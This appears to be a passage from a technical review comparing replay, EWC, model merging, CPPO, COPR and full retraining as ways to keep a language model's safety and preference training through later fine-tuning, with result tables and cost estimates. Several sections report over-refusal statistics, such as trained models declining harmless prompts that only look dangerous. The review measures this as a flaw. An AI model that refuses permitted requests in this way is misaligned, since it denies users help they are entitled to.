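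To measure safety, they gave the final models harmful requests from three test collections. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 3, labeled each response safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses, followed by the percentage score on the new task.

| Method | After maths | After film reviews | After code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
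| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Merging (MagMax) | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

Dark experience replay, which stores the safety-trained model's outputs along with old examples, almost eliminated unsafe responses after all three tasks. The model scored 1 to 3 points lower on the new tasks than it did with no remedy. The maths test had only 500 questions, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

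Both MagMax and EWC left more unsafe responses than dark experience replay and learned less in two of the three tasks. MagMax protected safety much better than EWC after maths, but the two were close after film reviews and code. On code, MagMax kept a score of 14.6%, while EWC's fell to 8.5%.

EWC's penalty seems to have been too weak for maths and too strong for code. In maths training, it lowered accuracy by only one point, but the model still responded unsafely to almost half of the harmful requests. In code training, it lowered the coding score by more than half. A developer would probably need to tune the penalty for each new dataset, which requires a way to measure safety during tuning.

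A-GEM did about as well as dark experience replay here, whereas its relative GEM did poorly on the six preference datasets. One likely reason is that solving maths problems rarely conflicts with refusing harmful requests, so A-GEM can remove the part of an update that would undo earlier training and keep nearly all of the rest. Helpfulness and harmlessness pairs conflict more often, which leaves less of the update to keep.

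Learning without Forgetting stores no old examples and works only on the new data, but it kept unsafe responses below 5% even when that data consisted of maths problems, which seem unlikely to help preserve refusals. These figures may contain a copying error, because for all three tasks the paper gives the same unsafe-response rates, to one decimal place, for clean data and for data containing harmful examples.

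When harmful examples made up a tenth of the new data, dark experience replay still kept unsafe responses rare, while A-GEM lost part of its advantage.

### Is this a fair test of merging?

Alssum and colleagues tried only one merging rule, MagMax, which adds scaled weight changes to the original model. The original model in this experiment had no safety training, so a scaling factor below 1, such as the 0.5 in MagMax's original tests, shrinks the changes that taught the model to refuse as well as those that taught it maths.

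A plain average of the models from before and after maths training might have preserved refusals much better than MagMax did. Both models have had safety training, so averaging keeps in full the part of the safety change that they share and moves the rest back towards the model from before maths training. Averaging repeatedly during training might have helped further, as it did when Kleiman and colleagues trained models on maths and then law.

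The results are more informative about replay than about merging, and they don't show how well either would work in sequential preference training. The safety stage used supervised examples, and none of the later tasks rewarded behaviour that conflicts with safety. If the second dataset had contained helpfulness pairs that favour fuller answers to borderline requests, each method would have faced a sharper trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

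### Fifty stored examples and needless refusals

Dark experience replay needed very few stored examples. In the main tests, the buffer was 5% of the size of the new dataset, or 250 examples for maths. Alssum and colleagues also compared buffers of 250, 150 and 50 examples when 10% of the maths data was harmful. The share of unsafe responses rose only from 2.3% with 250 examples to 2.4% with 150 and 3.5% with 50, and maths accuracy stayed between 20% and 22%.

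Fifty examples may be enough because a model that learns to decline one kind of harmful request often declines others as well. Preferences about tone, honesty and medical advice have less in common, so they would probably need more examples. The average unsafe rate could also obscure failures on some requests, such as a rare type that none of the 50 examples resembles.

The protection came with more refusals of harmless requests. Alssum and colleagues measured these refusals on three collections of prompts that look dangerous but are not, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. When harmful examples again made up 10% of the new data, the model trained with dark experience replay refused 14.4% of these prompts after training on maths, 8.9% after film reviews and 16.1% after code. The rate was about 1% without a remedy and between 1.4% and 3.0% with Learning without Forgetting.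 Alssum and colleagues did not report refusals for MagMax or EWC.

The safety-trained model's own refusal rate before the second task would be a better baseline than the 1% figure, which comes from models that also gave unsafe responses to more than three quarters of the harmful requests. If the safety-trained model already refused 15% of harmless prompts, replay preserved an existing fault, but if it refused 2%, replay made it more cautious than the developer had intended.

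The contents of the buffer may have contributed to the needless refusals. The original safety data included harmless requests with useful answers, but the buffer held only harmful requests and refusals. Storing both kinds would keep training the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, though it would require a few more examples. Developers who use replay to preserve safety training should therefore test for needless refusals as well as unsafe responses.

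### CPPO and penalties on preference data

Some methods were designed specifically for preferences that change over time. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, modified PPO for cases where the developer no longer has the old data. For each response $x$ that the model writes, training increases

$$\alpha(x)\,L_{\text{PPO}}(x) - \beta(x)\big(\log \pi_\theta(x) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(x)\big)^2,$$

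leaving out a term that PPO uses to estimate future rewards. $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual PPO objective, and the squared term penalizes changes from the old model's probabilities. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the model learns from a response and how firmly it keeps its old behaviour:

- If a response is likely and has a high reward, both weights go up, because the old model was already doing well.
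- If it is likely but has a low reward, or unlikely but has a high reward, $\alpha$ goes up and $\beta$ goes down, so that the model can change.
- If it is unlikely and has a low reward, both weights go down, because the response may be noise.

CPPO is a form of regularization that protects only the old behaviour that still earns a high reward. The reward comes from the newest reward model, so if that model no longer gives high scores to the cautious answers people once preferred, CPPO will stop protecting them.

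Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by penalizing changes to the reward model's important weights. They used MAS, a method related to EWC that measures a weight's importance by how strongly it affects the model's outputs. They trained the reward model on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, first for posts about relationships and then for posts from 28 other categories, such as books, travel and cooking.

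After training on the first part, the reward model ranked 74.4% of the relationship pairs correctly. Training on the second part lowered this to 69.7% without the penalty and 72.0% with it, so the penalty prevented about half of the loss. The penalty only slightly reduced accuracy on the new pairs, from 75.0% to 74.8%. The relationship test had about 45,000 pairs, so the 2.3-point difference is unlikely to be sampling error.

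This is good evidence that a penalty on weight changes can protect earlier preferences. However, it comes from a reward model, not a model that writes responses. The two parts also had the same goal, a good summary, and it is easier for a penalty to protect earlier preferences when the new ones agree with them.

Later comparisons did not find CPPO consistently better than replay. When Li and colleagues ran it on their six datasets, its final average was 25.9, close to EWC's 26.1 and well below replay's 32.2.

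### COPR and the value of stored preferences

*COPR* (2025), whose lead author also led the work on CPPO, combines a replay buffer with a limit on how far each preference can shift. Instead of rewarding ever wider margins, as DPO does, it gives each response $y$ to a prompt a target share of the probability:

$$P^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\exp(A(y)/\beta)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{old}}(y')\exp(A(y')/\beta)}$$

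The sum covers the responses that people ranked for that prompt, and $A(y)$ is a bounded score based on the ranking. Suppose the old model gives two responses equal probability, and $A/\beta$ is 1 for the preferred one and −1 for the other. The target shares are then 88% and 12%. Training moves the preferred response's share towards 88% and does not push it higher.

When training on the next dataset, COPR stores some of the old prompts with their target shares and penalizes the model for moving above or below those shares. The penalty grows whenever the model is further from the old targets than it was at the start of the stage. This is in effect dark experience replay applied to whole responses.

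The main experiment trained Llama-7B to answer questions from HH-RLHF, then to summarize Reddit posts, and finally to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A separate preference model for each task scored the results from 0 to 1. Each average below is the mean of the three final scores.

| Method | Final score on HH-RLHF | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no remedy | 0.772 | 0.708 | −0.043 |
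| Supervised, L2 penalty | 0.780 | 0.728 | −0.024 |
| Supervised, EWC | 0.792 | 0.736 | −0.013 |
| Supervised, dark experience replay (DER++) | 0.817 | 0.743 | −0.018 |
| Supervised, full retraining | 0.825 | 0.749 | – |
| CPPO | 0.821 | 0.742 | −0.031 |
| DPO with 5% replay | 0.828 | 0.758 | −0.024 |
| COPR | 0.866 | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| RLHF, full retraining | 0.867 | 0.786 | – |

Among the supervised versions, EWC forgot slightly less, while dark experience replay had a slightly higher final average. The averages differ by only 0.007, and each has a reported uncertainty of about 0.005, so this difference is not reliable. Replay had a clearer lead on HH-RLHF, the earliest dataset.

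The table has no version of DPO without replay, so it can't show how much replay helped DPO. A test of COPR's separate parts provides some of the most direct evidence that replay preserves earlier preferences. Without any protection for old preferences, the final average was 0.712 and backward transfer was −0.056. Plain replay raised these to 0.752 and −0.025, and COPR's penalty raised them to 0.778 and −0.019. Replay alone thus provided about 60% of the gain in the final average.

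An earlier version of *COPR* (2024) varied the amount of stored data. With 1% of the old examples, about 350 from HH-RLHF, the final average was 0.764 and backward transfer was −0.041. These rose to 0.778 and −0.022 with 2%, and to 0.784 and −0.019 with 10%. Storing 2% therefore gave most of the benefit of storing 10%, but these runs also used COPR's penalty, and plain replay might need more stored data.

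Responses from DPO with replay also became repetitive. Only 42% of their two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 66% for COPR and 69% for text written by people. The margin between preferred and rejected responses in the buffer kept growing during training, as one would expect if each stage pushes the same stored pairs further apart. However, DPO can also reduce variety without replay. Developers who replay preference pairs could limit the risk of repetition by checking these margins during training.

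A second experiment divided preferences from 18 Reddit communities into three groups and trained on each group in turn. CPPO had the highest average, 0.890, ahead of full retraining with RLHF at 0.879, COPR at 0.877 and DPO with replay at 0.858. The scores for CPPO and full retraining each varied by more than 0.04 between runs, so the ranking is uncertain. CPPO probably did better than in the first experiment because all three groups involved the same kind of task, which one reward model can cover more easily.

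Chen and colleagues argue that continual alignment also requires deciding which values to keep, update or apply only in certain contexts. COPR's penalty grows when an old preference weakens, whatever the reason, so the developer has to make that decision.

### Merging models trained on preferences

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) used merging to stabilize repeated rounds of DPO. Fu and Xue trained Llama-3.2-3B on helpfulness data from HH-RLHF for three rounds. After each round, the model generated new responses, and a reward model ranked them to make the next set of preference pairs. They then swapped the labels on 10% of the pairs to imitate annotator mistakes.

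In sequential training, DPO usually uses the model from the previous round as its reference, so errors learned in one round carry over to the next. TPMM-DPO instead uses a weighted average of the models from all rounds so far. It learns the weights from preference pairs, with an extra term that prevents one model from getting nearly all the weight. The average serves only as the reference, and the final model is the unmerged one from the last round.

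The table gives win rates against the model from before DPO, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano. UltraFeedback tests prompts from outside the training data.

| Reference model | Helpfulness, rounds 1 to 3 | UltraFeedback, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous round's model | 56.8, 61.5, 59.7 | 54.2, 57.4, 51.1 |
| Simple average | 56.8, 62.4, 63.7 | 54.2, 57.0, 57.2 |
| Learned weights | 56.8, 62.9, 68.4 | 54.2, 57.6, 58.7 |

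With the standard reference, the third round undid some of the earlier progress, especially on UltraFeedback. Even a simple average prevented this. Learned weights also helped when all labels were correct, raising the final helpfulness win rate from 63.9% to 70.8%. When half or more of the labels were wrong, neither method ended up meaningfully better than the starting model.

The experiment used the same preference in every round, so it doesn't test whether merging preserves an earlier norm after training on a different one. Merging weights learned only from preference pairs for the new norm could work against preserving the earlier one, because they would favour whichever models best fit the new norm. A simple average, or weights learned from both old and new pairs, would be a safer starting point.

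*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives more direct evidence on combining different preferences. In its experiment, one copy of GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, learned helpfulness and another learned harmlessness. The merge added both task vectors to the original model, scaled by a single factor chosen on validation data. With DPO, merging lowered the helpfulness score from 0.668 to 0.641 and the harmlessness score from 0.645 to 0.619. With supervised training, both scores fell by more than 0.10.

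DPO's task vectors also overlapped far less than those from supervised training, which may be why they interfered less when added. This is encouraging for merging, because helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. But the two copies were trained separately from the same starting point, whereas in sequential preference training the second run can overwrite what the model learned in the first before any merge. The experiment also didn't include replay or EWC, so it can't show whether either would have lost less than merging did.

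## Can merging match retraining on all the accumulated preference data?

In two studies that used DPO, merging matched or beat training on mixed data, though both studies used mixtures that could probably have been better. In tests of new skills such as coding, training on all the data usually taught the model more than merging did. Most of these studies trained several models separately from one starting point and then merged them, whereas in sequential preference training each model starts from the last one. The results therefore apply most directly to a developer who trains each new round from the original model, using only the new preference pairs, and then merges the models.

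### When full retraining is not an upper bound

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues treat a model trained on all the data as an upper bound, as Buzzega and colleagues do. Full retraining minimizes the actual loss on every dataset, but the value of a low loss depends on the quality of the data, and old preference data can be wrong in several ways.

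Old and new labels may contradict each other. Suppose a share $p$ of the examples prefers response 1 to response 2 under an old policy, and the rest prefer response 2 under a new one. With $m$ as the reward margin in favour of response 1, the average DPO loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(m) = p$, or $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With 3,000 old examples and 1,000 new ones, the best margin is about 1.1 in favour of the response that the new policy forbids. Full retraining would therefore preserve the outdated rule unless the developer removed or relabelled the old pairs. Plain sequential training would at least push the model towards the new rule.

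Unequal dataset sizes cause a similar problem. Giving every dataset the same total weight corrects for size, but *AutoMixAlign* (2025) argues that this can make a model concentrate on easy tasks at the expense of harder ones. The paper proposes a way to adjust the weights during DPO instead.

Full retraining also reuses responses from older, weaker models. If both responses in a pair contain mistakes that the current model rarely makes, learning to choose between them may not help much. Meta ran DPO for Llama 3 mainly on the newest batches, which suggests that this matters in practice. None of the comparisons below isolates the effect, so its size is unknown.

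### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

The most extensive comparison on preference data is *Mix Data or Merge Models?* by Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025). They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on ten preference datasets, which they divided into five groups by what the labels measured. For merging, they trained one model on each group and combined the five. For mixing, they trained a single model on data from all the groups and tried three ways of choosing the mixture.

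The table shows some of the results. The first four columns of scores are for Llama, and higher is better in all of them. The overall gain is the average percentage improvement over the original model in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Harmlessness is the mean of the two columns on harmful and harmless requests.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered | Overall gain, Llama | Overall gain, Mistral |
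|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – | – |
| Mix, fixed ratio | 59.7 | 54.7 | 92.1 | 35.4 | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Mix, filtered for conflict | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| Plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| TIES | 58.8 | 54.3 | 89.1 | 29.1 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| TSVM | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% | 3.4% |

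TSVM splits each layer's weight change into components, keeps the strongest, and makes the components from different models perpendicular before adding them, so they interfere less. RESM, which Yang and colleagues propose, also adjusts how much each model contributes to a layer and how many components to keep. Only these two of the 13 merging methods beat the best mixture on both Llama and Mistral.

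The choice of training data mattered about as much as the choice between mixing data and merging models. Filtering out data that made the objectives conflict raised the gain on Llama from 3.9% to 10.2%. A Llama model trained only on the data labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness gained 9.7%, far more than the model trained on all ten datasets at a fixed ratio. But on Mistral, training on the same data lowered the honesty score from 62.2 to 50.6, and the fixed-ratio mixture did better overall.

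The published gain for the filtered mixture on Llama is also slightly too high. The mixture's individual scores give a gain of about 8.8%, a little below the 9.6% Yang and colleagues report for a weighted average of the five models. Averaging models with well-chosen weights can therefore roughly match a carefully filtered mixture, at least on these tests.

TSVM and RESM owed most of their advantage on Llama to fewer needless refusals. The original model answered only 27% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, and RESM raised this to 69%. RESM slightly lowered the rate of safe responses to harmful requests, from 91.2% to 89.9%, while both mixtures raised it to 92.1%. A developer who cares most about refusing harmful requests might prefer either mixture, despite the lower overall gain. The filtered mixture also scored higher than RESM on helpfulness for Llama, which Yang and colleagues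 acknowledge as a weakness of their method.

### Merging instead of three rounds of DPO

Yang and colleagues also trained each model in three rounds, first on helpfulness and honesty, then on helpfulness and harmlessness, and finally on helpfulness alone. They compared the result with merged models trained from the same starting point. Only the first round had honesty labels, so the honesty score roughly measures how well the model kept an earlier preference.

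| Method | Llama: honesty | Llama: overall gain | Mistral: honesty | Mistral: overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 56.0 | 5.7% | 61.3 | −0.2% |
| After all three rounds | 53.2 | 12.2% | 57.4 | 0.4% |
| Plain average | 53.2 | 9.7% | 59.2 | 0.5% |
| RESM | 54.5 | 14.6% | 59.2 | 2.8% |

Sequential training lowered honesty by 2.8 points on Llama and 3.9 on Mistral. RESM preserved more honesty on both models, and a plain average helped only on Mistral. The honesty test has 500 prompts, so each score has a margin of error of about 4 points. The differences between methods are all smaller than that.

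Of these experiments, this one is closest to the situation of a developer with several rounds of preference data. Yang and colleagues did not train a model on the combined data from the three rounds, so it is unclear whether full retraining would have preserved more honesty than RESM.

### Safety and general skill in six languages

An earlier study with the same main title, *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion. The researchers trained one version of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, on general data and another on safety data, then merged the two. For comparison, they trained a model on a mix of both kinds of data, with about 15% safety examples.

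GPT-4 judged the responses in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. Each cell below gives the percentage reduction in harmful responses, then the win rate on general prompts, both measured against the original model.

| Method | Supervised training | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4 / 70.0 | 39.2 / 70.7 |
| Mix, 15% safety | 56.6 / 67.4 | 54.7 / 71.0 |
| Safety data only | 64.4 / 64.8 | 68.2 / 75.0 |
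| Plain weighted average | 49.1 / 76.0 | 48.6 / 75.0 |
| SLERP | 58.2 / 72.6 | 57.8 / 78.0 |
| TIES | 45.2 / 74.9 | 65.1 / 63.6 |
| DARE-TIES | 56.1 / 70.0 | 55.9 / 78.5 |

SLERP, which interpolates between the two sets of weights along an arc rather than a straight line, beat the mixture on both measures at both training stages. The weighted average did better than the mixture on general prompts but worse on safety. TIES did the reverse with DPO, so which objective improved depended on the merging method.

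The mixture was not a strong baseline, however. With DPO, the model trained only on safety data did better on both measures than the model trained on the mixture, which suggests that 15% was too little safety data. Aakanksha and colleagues searched over several settings for the merges but compared them with only this one mixture, so a fair test would search over mixtures as well.

SLERP's safety advantage after supervised training also came from only two languages. It reduced harmful responses by 65.1% in Hindi, compared with 47.3% for the mixture, and did somewhat better in French. The mixture was safer in the other four languages, including English.

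In a second test, Aakanksha and colleagues merged models by language instead of objective. They trained a separate supervised model for each of six languages, with safety examples in every dataset, and combined them with TIES. The merged model beat one trained on a single multilingual mixture by up to 6.6 points on harm reduction and 3.8 on general win rate. But merging only the English, French and Spanish models beat merging all six by about 2 points on safety and 6 on general prompts, so adding more models may cause interference. This could be a problem for a developer with many rounds to merge.

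### Does merging work better after DPO?

Aakanksha and colleagues tested four merging methods. On average, merging DPO models improved safety by 2.2 points over the mixture, while merging supervised models reduced it by 4.6 points. General performance improved in both cases, but more with the supervised models.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* also found that merging lowered scores less after DPO than after supervised training. Besides the helpfulness and harmlessness test described earlier, it merged GPT-2 Medium models trained on HH-RLHF helpfulness and on UltraFeedback. With DPO, merging lowered the two scores from 0.668 to 0.632 and from 0.572 to 0.558. With supervised training, they fell from 0.631 to 0.518 and from 0.535 to 0.505. The experiment had no model trained on both datasets, so it doesn't show whether merging matches retraining.

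A developer can also merge first and run DPO afterwards. Aakanksha and colleagues merged supervised models with SLERP and then trained the result with DPO. This reduced harmful responses by 61.2%, compared with 57.8% for merging after DPO, but the general win rate was 74.0% instead of 78.0%. The better order therefore depends on whether safety or general performance matters more.

### Adding new skills to a general assistant

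Evidence from supervised training is less favourable to merging, particularly for adding several skills. In *Merge to Learn*, Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B as a general assistant on about 275,000 examples from the Tülu V2 collection. They then added three skills: understanding scientific papers, writing code and refusing harmful requests.

They compared three ways of adding the skills. For continued fine-tuning, they trained the assistant further on the new examples. For retraining, they started again from Llama 2 and used the old and new examples together. For merging, they trained a separate model from Llama 2 on each skill and added its task vector to the assistant, scaling the vector by the size of the skill's dataset relative to the general one. The table shows the results with all three skills.

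| Method | General | Science | Coding | Safety | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 49.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Continued fine-tuning | 40.3 | 37.9 | 58.2 | 99.8 | 16.0 |
| Retraining | 50.1 | 39.2 | 57.9 | 95.0 | 37.2 |
| Merging | 51.1 | 26.6 | 45.3 | 84.0 | 93.2 |

Merging kept the assistant's general abilities as well as retraining did, but it improved coding only 38% as much and didn't improve science. The safety and coding task vectors seem to have interfered with science performance. Adding both without the science vector lowered the science score to 18.8, although adding either one alone left it at about 25.

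Merging's one large advantage was that the model still answered 93.2% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 37.2% after retraining. The safety dataset contained only harmful prompts and refusals, so retraining probably taught the model to refuse too broadly. Adding harmless prompts with useful answers might have solved the problem without merging. The merged model may also have answered more of these requests partly because it learned less of the safety data, since its safety score was 11 points lower.

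When Morrison and colleagues added only science and chose each method's best setting on validation data, merging and retraining were much closer. Merging scored 47.1 on general tests and 38.2 on science, while retraining scored 50.6 and 37.8. They report that merging took 479 training steps, about 4% of the 11,766 for retraining.

The 4% figure depends on how many mixtures the developer tries. The retraining total covers five complete runs with different amounts of science data, whereas merging needed one run and then tested five coefficients without further training. By the same count, a single retraining run with all the data would take about 2,630 steps, and merging would take about 18% as many. That is still a large saving, but only if the general assistant already exists.

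Morrison and colleagues also tested a merge closer to sequential preference training. They fine-tuned the general assistant on the new skill, then averaged the result with the assistant from before that training. This could match or exceed the other merges on the new skill, but it lost much more general ability than adding a task vector from a separate training run that started from Llama 2. Training in parallel may therefore partly explain why merging performed well in these studies, and a developer who merges after sequential training should not expect the same results.

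### Larger tests of merged and jointly trained models

He, Zeng and colleagues tested eight merging methods on a wider range of models in *MergeBench* (2025). They trained Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters to specialize in instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding or safety. Most of the training was supervised, with some reinforcement learning for mathematics. They compared the merged models with a single model trained on all five tasks.

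The jointly trained models were generally better than the merged ones at the five tasks, especially when the tasks did not conflict and the data was well balanced. The merged models kept more of the original model's general abilities, such as reading comprehension and translation. *Merge to Learn* found a similar pattern, with merged models preserving old abilities well but often learning less from the new data.

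Merging worked better with larger models and with models that were already instruction-tuned. The table gives the percentage of the specialists' performance that a plain average retained.

| Model family | Small, pre-trained only | Large, pre-trained only | Large, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (3B and 8B) | 57.0 | 81.1 | 88.6 |
| Gemma (2B and 9B) | 66.4 | 89.4 | 98.3 |

He et al. suggest that instruction tuning helps because the specialist models then share more of their training and are closer together. This is encouraging for preference training, which usually starts from an instruction-tuned model.

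Fisher-weighted averaging did not improve on plain averaging. Across all eight starting models, it retained 83.0% of the specialists' performance, compared with 83.1% for plain averaging. Fisher-weighted averaging matched full retraining in the earlier worked example only because that example used the exact curvature. He and colleagues suspect that the diagonal estimate misses too much of the curvature in a real language model.

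In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) compared merging with joint reinforcement learning on tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. McClendon trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on easy tasks, another on harder ones, and a third on both, then merged the first two with TIES and with RAM+, a method designed for models trained by reinforcement learning.

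All the trained models completed 12% to 16% of 168 test tasks, up from 6.6% for the original model, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that merging matches joint training, because a test this small could easily miss a gap of several percentage points. When McClendon gave partial credit for unfinished tasks, the merged models scored below the unmerged ones. Easy and hard tasks in the same apps also conflict much less than opposing preferences do.

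Existing theory is little help in predicting when merging will match joint training after reinforcement learning. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) notes that theoretical work on merging has mostly covered models trained with supervised learning.

### Replay against merging in pre-training

Ibrahim and colleagues found that replay worked much better than merging, but their experiment was on pre-training. They trained models on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a text collection, and then on 300 billion tokens from another collection, SlimPajama, with 5% of the training mix replayed from the Pile. For merging, they trained a separate model on SlimPajama and combined it with the Pile model using TIES, at the same total compute.

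With 10 billion parameters, the replay model averaged 47.7 on English benchmarks, while the best merge reached 41.9. With 405 million parameters, the scores were 35.1 and 32.1. The benchmarks measure general abilities. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the merging experiments as preliminary.

The setup made merging unusually difficult because the two models had trained separately on hundreds of billions of tokens. Models fine-tuned only briefly from the same pre-trained model are much closer together. Ibrahim and colleagues also tried merging the continually trained models back into the Pile model, but this did not improve on replay alone.

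In their main result, continued training with replay and a suitable learning-rate schedule roughly matched a model trained from scratch on all the data, using much less compute. LifeAlign, which also uses replay, came similarly close to full retraining on six preference datasets. Replay is therefore a serious alternative to both merging and full retraining for developers who still have the old data.

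### What developers report doing

Merging was still rare in the main training pipelines of large language models when He and colleagues reviewed it in 2025. The two exceptions they name are Meta, which averaged Llama 3 models trained with different settings to make the result more robust, and Cohere, which merged separately trained specialists to build Command A. Cohere's method resembles the parallel training in the experiments above. In their description, neither company merged a model from a new preference round with an older one to prevent forgetting.

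Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek also used replay at large scale when it continued pre-training DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion tokens, drawing 30% of the mix from the earlier pre-training data. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its general language ability.

For preference data itself, the clearest example of full retraining in practice is still the weekly retraining of Anthropic's assistant by Bai and colleagues.

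## What does each method cost in compute and stored data?

Full retraining uses the most compute because each round repeats all the earlier ones. Suppose a developer collects $N$ preference pairs in each of $k$ rounds, and each training run goes through its data once. Full retraining processes $N$ pairs in the first round, $2N$ in the second and $kN$ in the last, for a total of

$$N(1+2+\dots+k) = \frac{Nk(k+1)}{2}.$$

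Sequential training on $k$ rounds of $N$ new pairs processes $Nk$ pairs in total, and merging adds no training. If replay adds $rN$ old pairs in every round after the first, the total is $Nk + rN(k-1)$. The table gives these totals for ten rounds of 50,000 pairs.

| Method | Pairs, all ten rounds | Pairs, tenth round only | GPU-hours, all ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 2,750,000 | 500,000 | 107 |
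| Sequential training, with or without merging | 500,000 | 50,000 | 19 |
| Replay, 20% | 590,000 | 60,000 | 23 |
| EWC, 1,000 pairs per importance estimate | 509,000 | 50,000 | 20 |

The GPU-hours are rough estimates for DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. They assume 1,000 tokens per pair and a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running the reference model takes two more.

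At $3 per GPU-hour, all ten rounds of full retraining would cost about $320. Human labels for the preference pairs would cost $500,000 at $1 each. Compute is therefore a weak reason to avoid full retraining at this scale. It matters more for much larger models and for RLHF, where the model also has to write responses during training. It also matters more for urgent fixes, because the tenth round of full retraining takes ten times as long as training on the new pairs alone.

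The gap is also small when there are few rounds. The three datasets in *COPR* have 74,900 training examples in total, and retraining after each one would process about 160,000, roughly twice as many.

Replay's total cost grows in proportion to the number of rounds only if each round replays the same amount of old data. A developer who replays 20% of all the old pairs in every round would process 950,000 pairs instead of 590,000. Keeping the amount fixed avoids this faster growth but leaves fewer pairs for each earlier dataset. By the tenth round, 10,000 replayed pairs must cover nine earlier datasets, or about 1,100 pairs each. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (Hickok, 2025) reports that replaying one old example for every new one doubles the cost of training, though better schedules can reduce the number of old examples needed.

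In *MeMo*, Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the compute needed for merging and full retraining on factual knowledge. They trained 14-billion-parameter models to answer questions about two sets of documents. Training one model on each set and merging the two models took about 48 GPU-hours, compared with 72 for training on the first set and then retraining on both. For ten sets, they project 240 GPU-hours for merging and 1,320 for retraining, the same 5.5 ratio as in the table above.

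The saving came with a large drop in accuracy, from 26.9% to 15.8% with one question-answering system and from 53.6% to 34.5% with another. These figures are for the best of 14 merge settings, and the 48 GPU-hours don't include the compute used to test those settings.

### The extra pass for EWC

EWC's importance estimate needs an extra pass through some of the data after each round. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) does this for a language model by computing the loss and its gradient for each sequence. Using all 50,000 pairs would take about three quarters as much compute as the training run. The table assumes a sample of 1,000 pairs after each of the first nine rounds, which adds less than 2% to the total compute.

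Processing several examples together is faster but can distort the estimate of the Fisher information. If two examples have gradients of +1 and −1 for a weight, their average is zero, so squaring the average makes the weight look unimportant. Squaring each gradient before averaging gives 1. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) reports that the most common way to compute the Fisher information in continual learning is even cruder than the empirical Fisher.

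*Fishers for Free?* reused the optimizer's squared gradients for merging, which avoids the extra pass needed for the usual Fisher estimate. In EWC, these values did slightly better than the usual estimate in three tests on small networks. They have a different scale, so a developer who switches to them would need to retune the penalty.

### Storage for a 7-billion-parameter model

Old preference data takes up much less space than the models trained on it. The sizes below are based on 16-bit weights, 32-bit importance values and about 4 kilobytes of text per preference pair.

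| Stored item | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| One full checkpoint | 14 GB |
| Ten full checkpoints | 140 GB |
| Ten LoRA adapters, each with 1% as many weights as the model | 1.4 GB |
| EWC importance values | 28 GB |
| Text of 500,000 preference pairs | 2 GB |
| Logits for 1,000 responses of 250 tokens | 16 GB |

EWC also needs the old weights as an anchor, which take up another 14 GB. If the previous round's model is also the DPO reference, the developer can use one copy for both. The importance values must be available during training, so they take up GPU memory as well as disk space. The space they need does not have to grow with the number of rounds if the developer keeps one running total, as in Huszár's version of EWC.

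The last row applies to dark experience replay. It assumes a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2, and one stored score per vocabulary entry for each response token. For a large buffer, keeping the old model and recomputing the scores would take less space.

Merging with a running average requires storing only the previous merged model and the new one. A developer who wants to try different combinations later must keep a checkpoint or adapter from every round.

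### Choosing the merge coefficient

Merging itself takes only simple arithmetic on the weights, so most of the compute goes to testing the results. *HR-Merge* (2026), which adds a correction to an existing merge, takes up to 21 evaluation passes to choose the size of the correction. *αTransfer* (Huang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) took between 1.1 and 4 hours to choose coefficients for a 4-billion-parameter language model with four tasks, and more than 10 hours for some image models with eight tasks.

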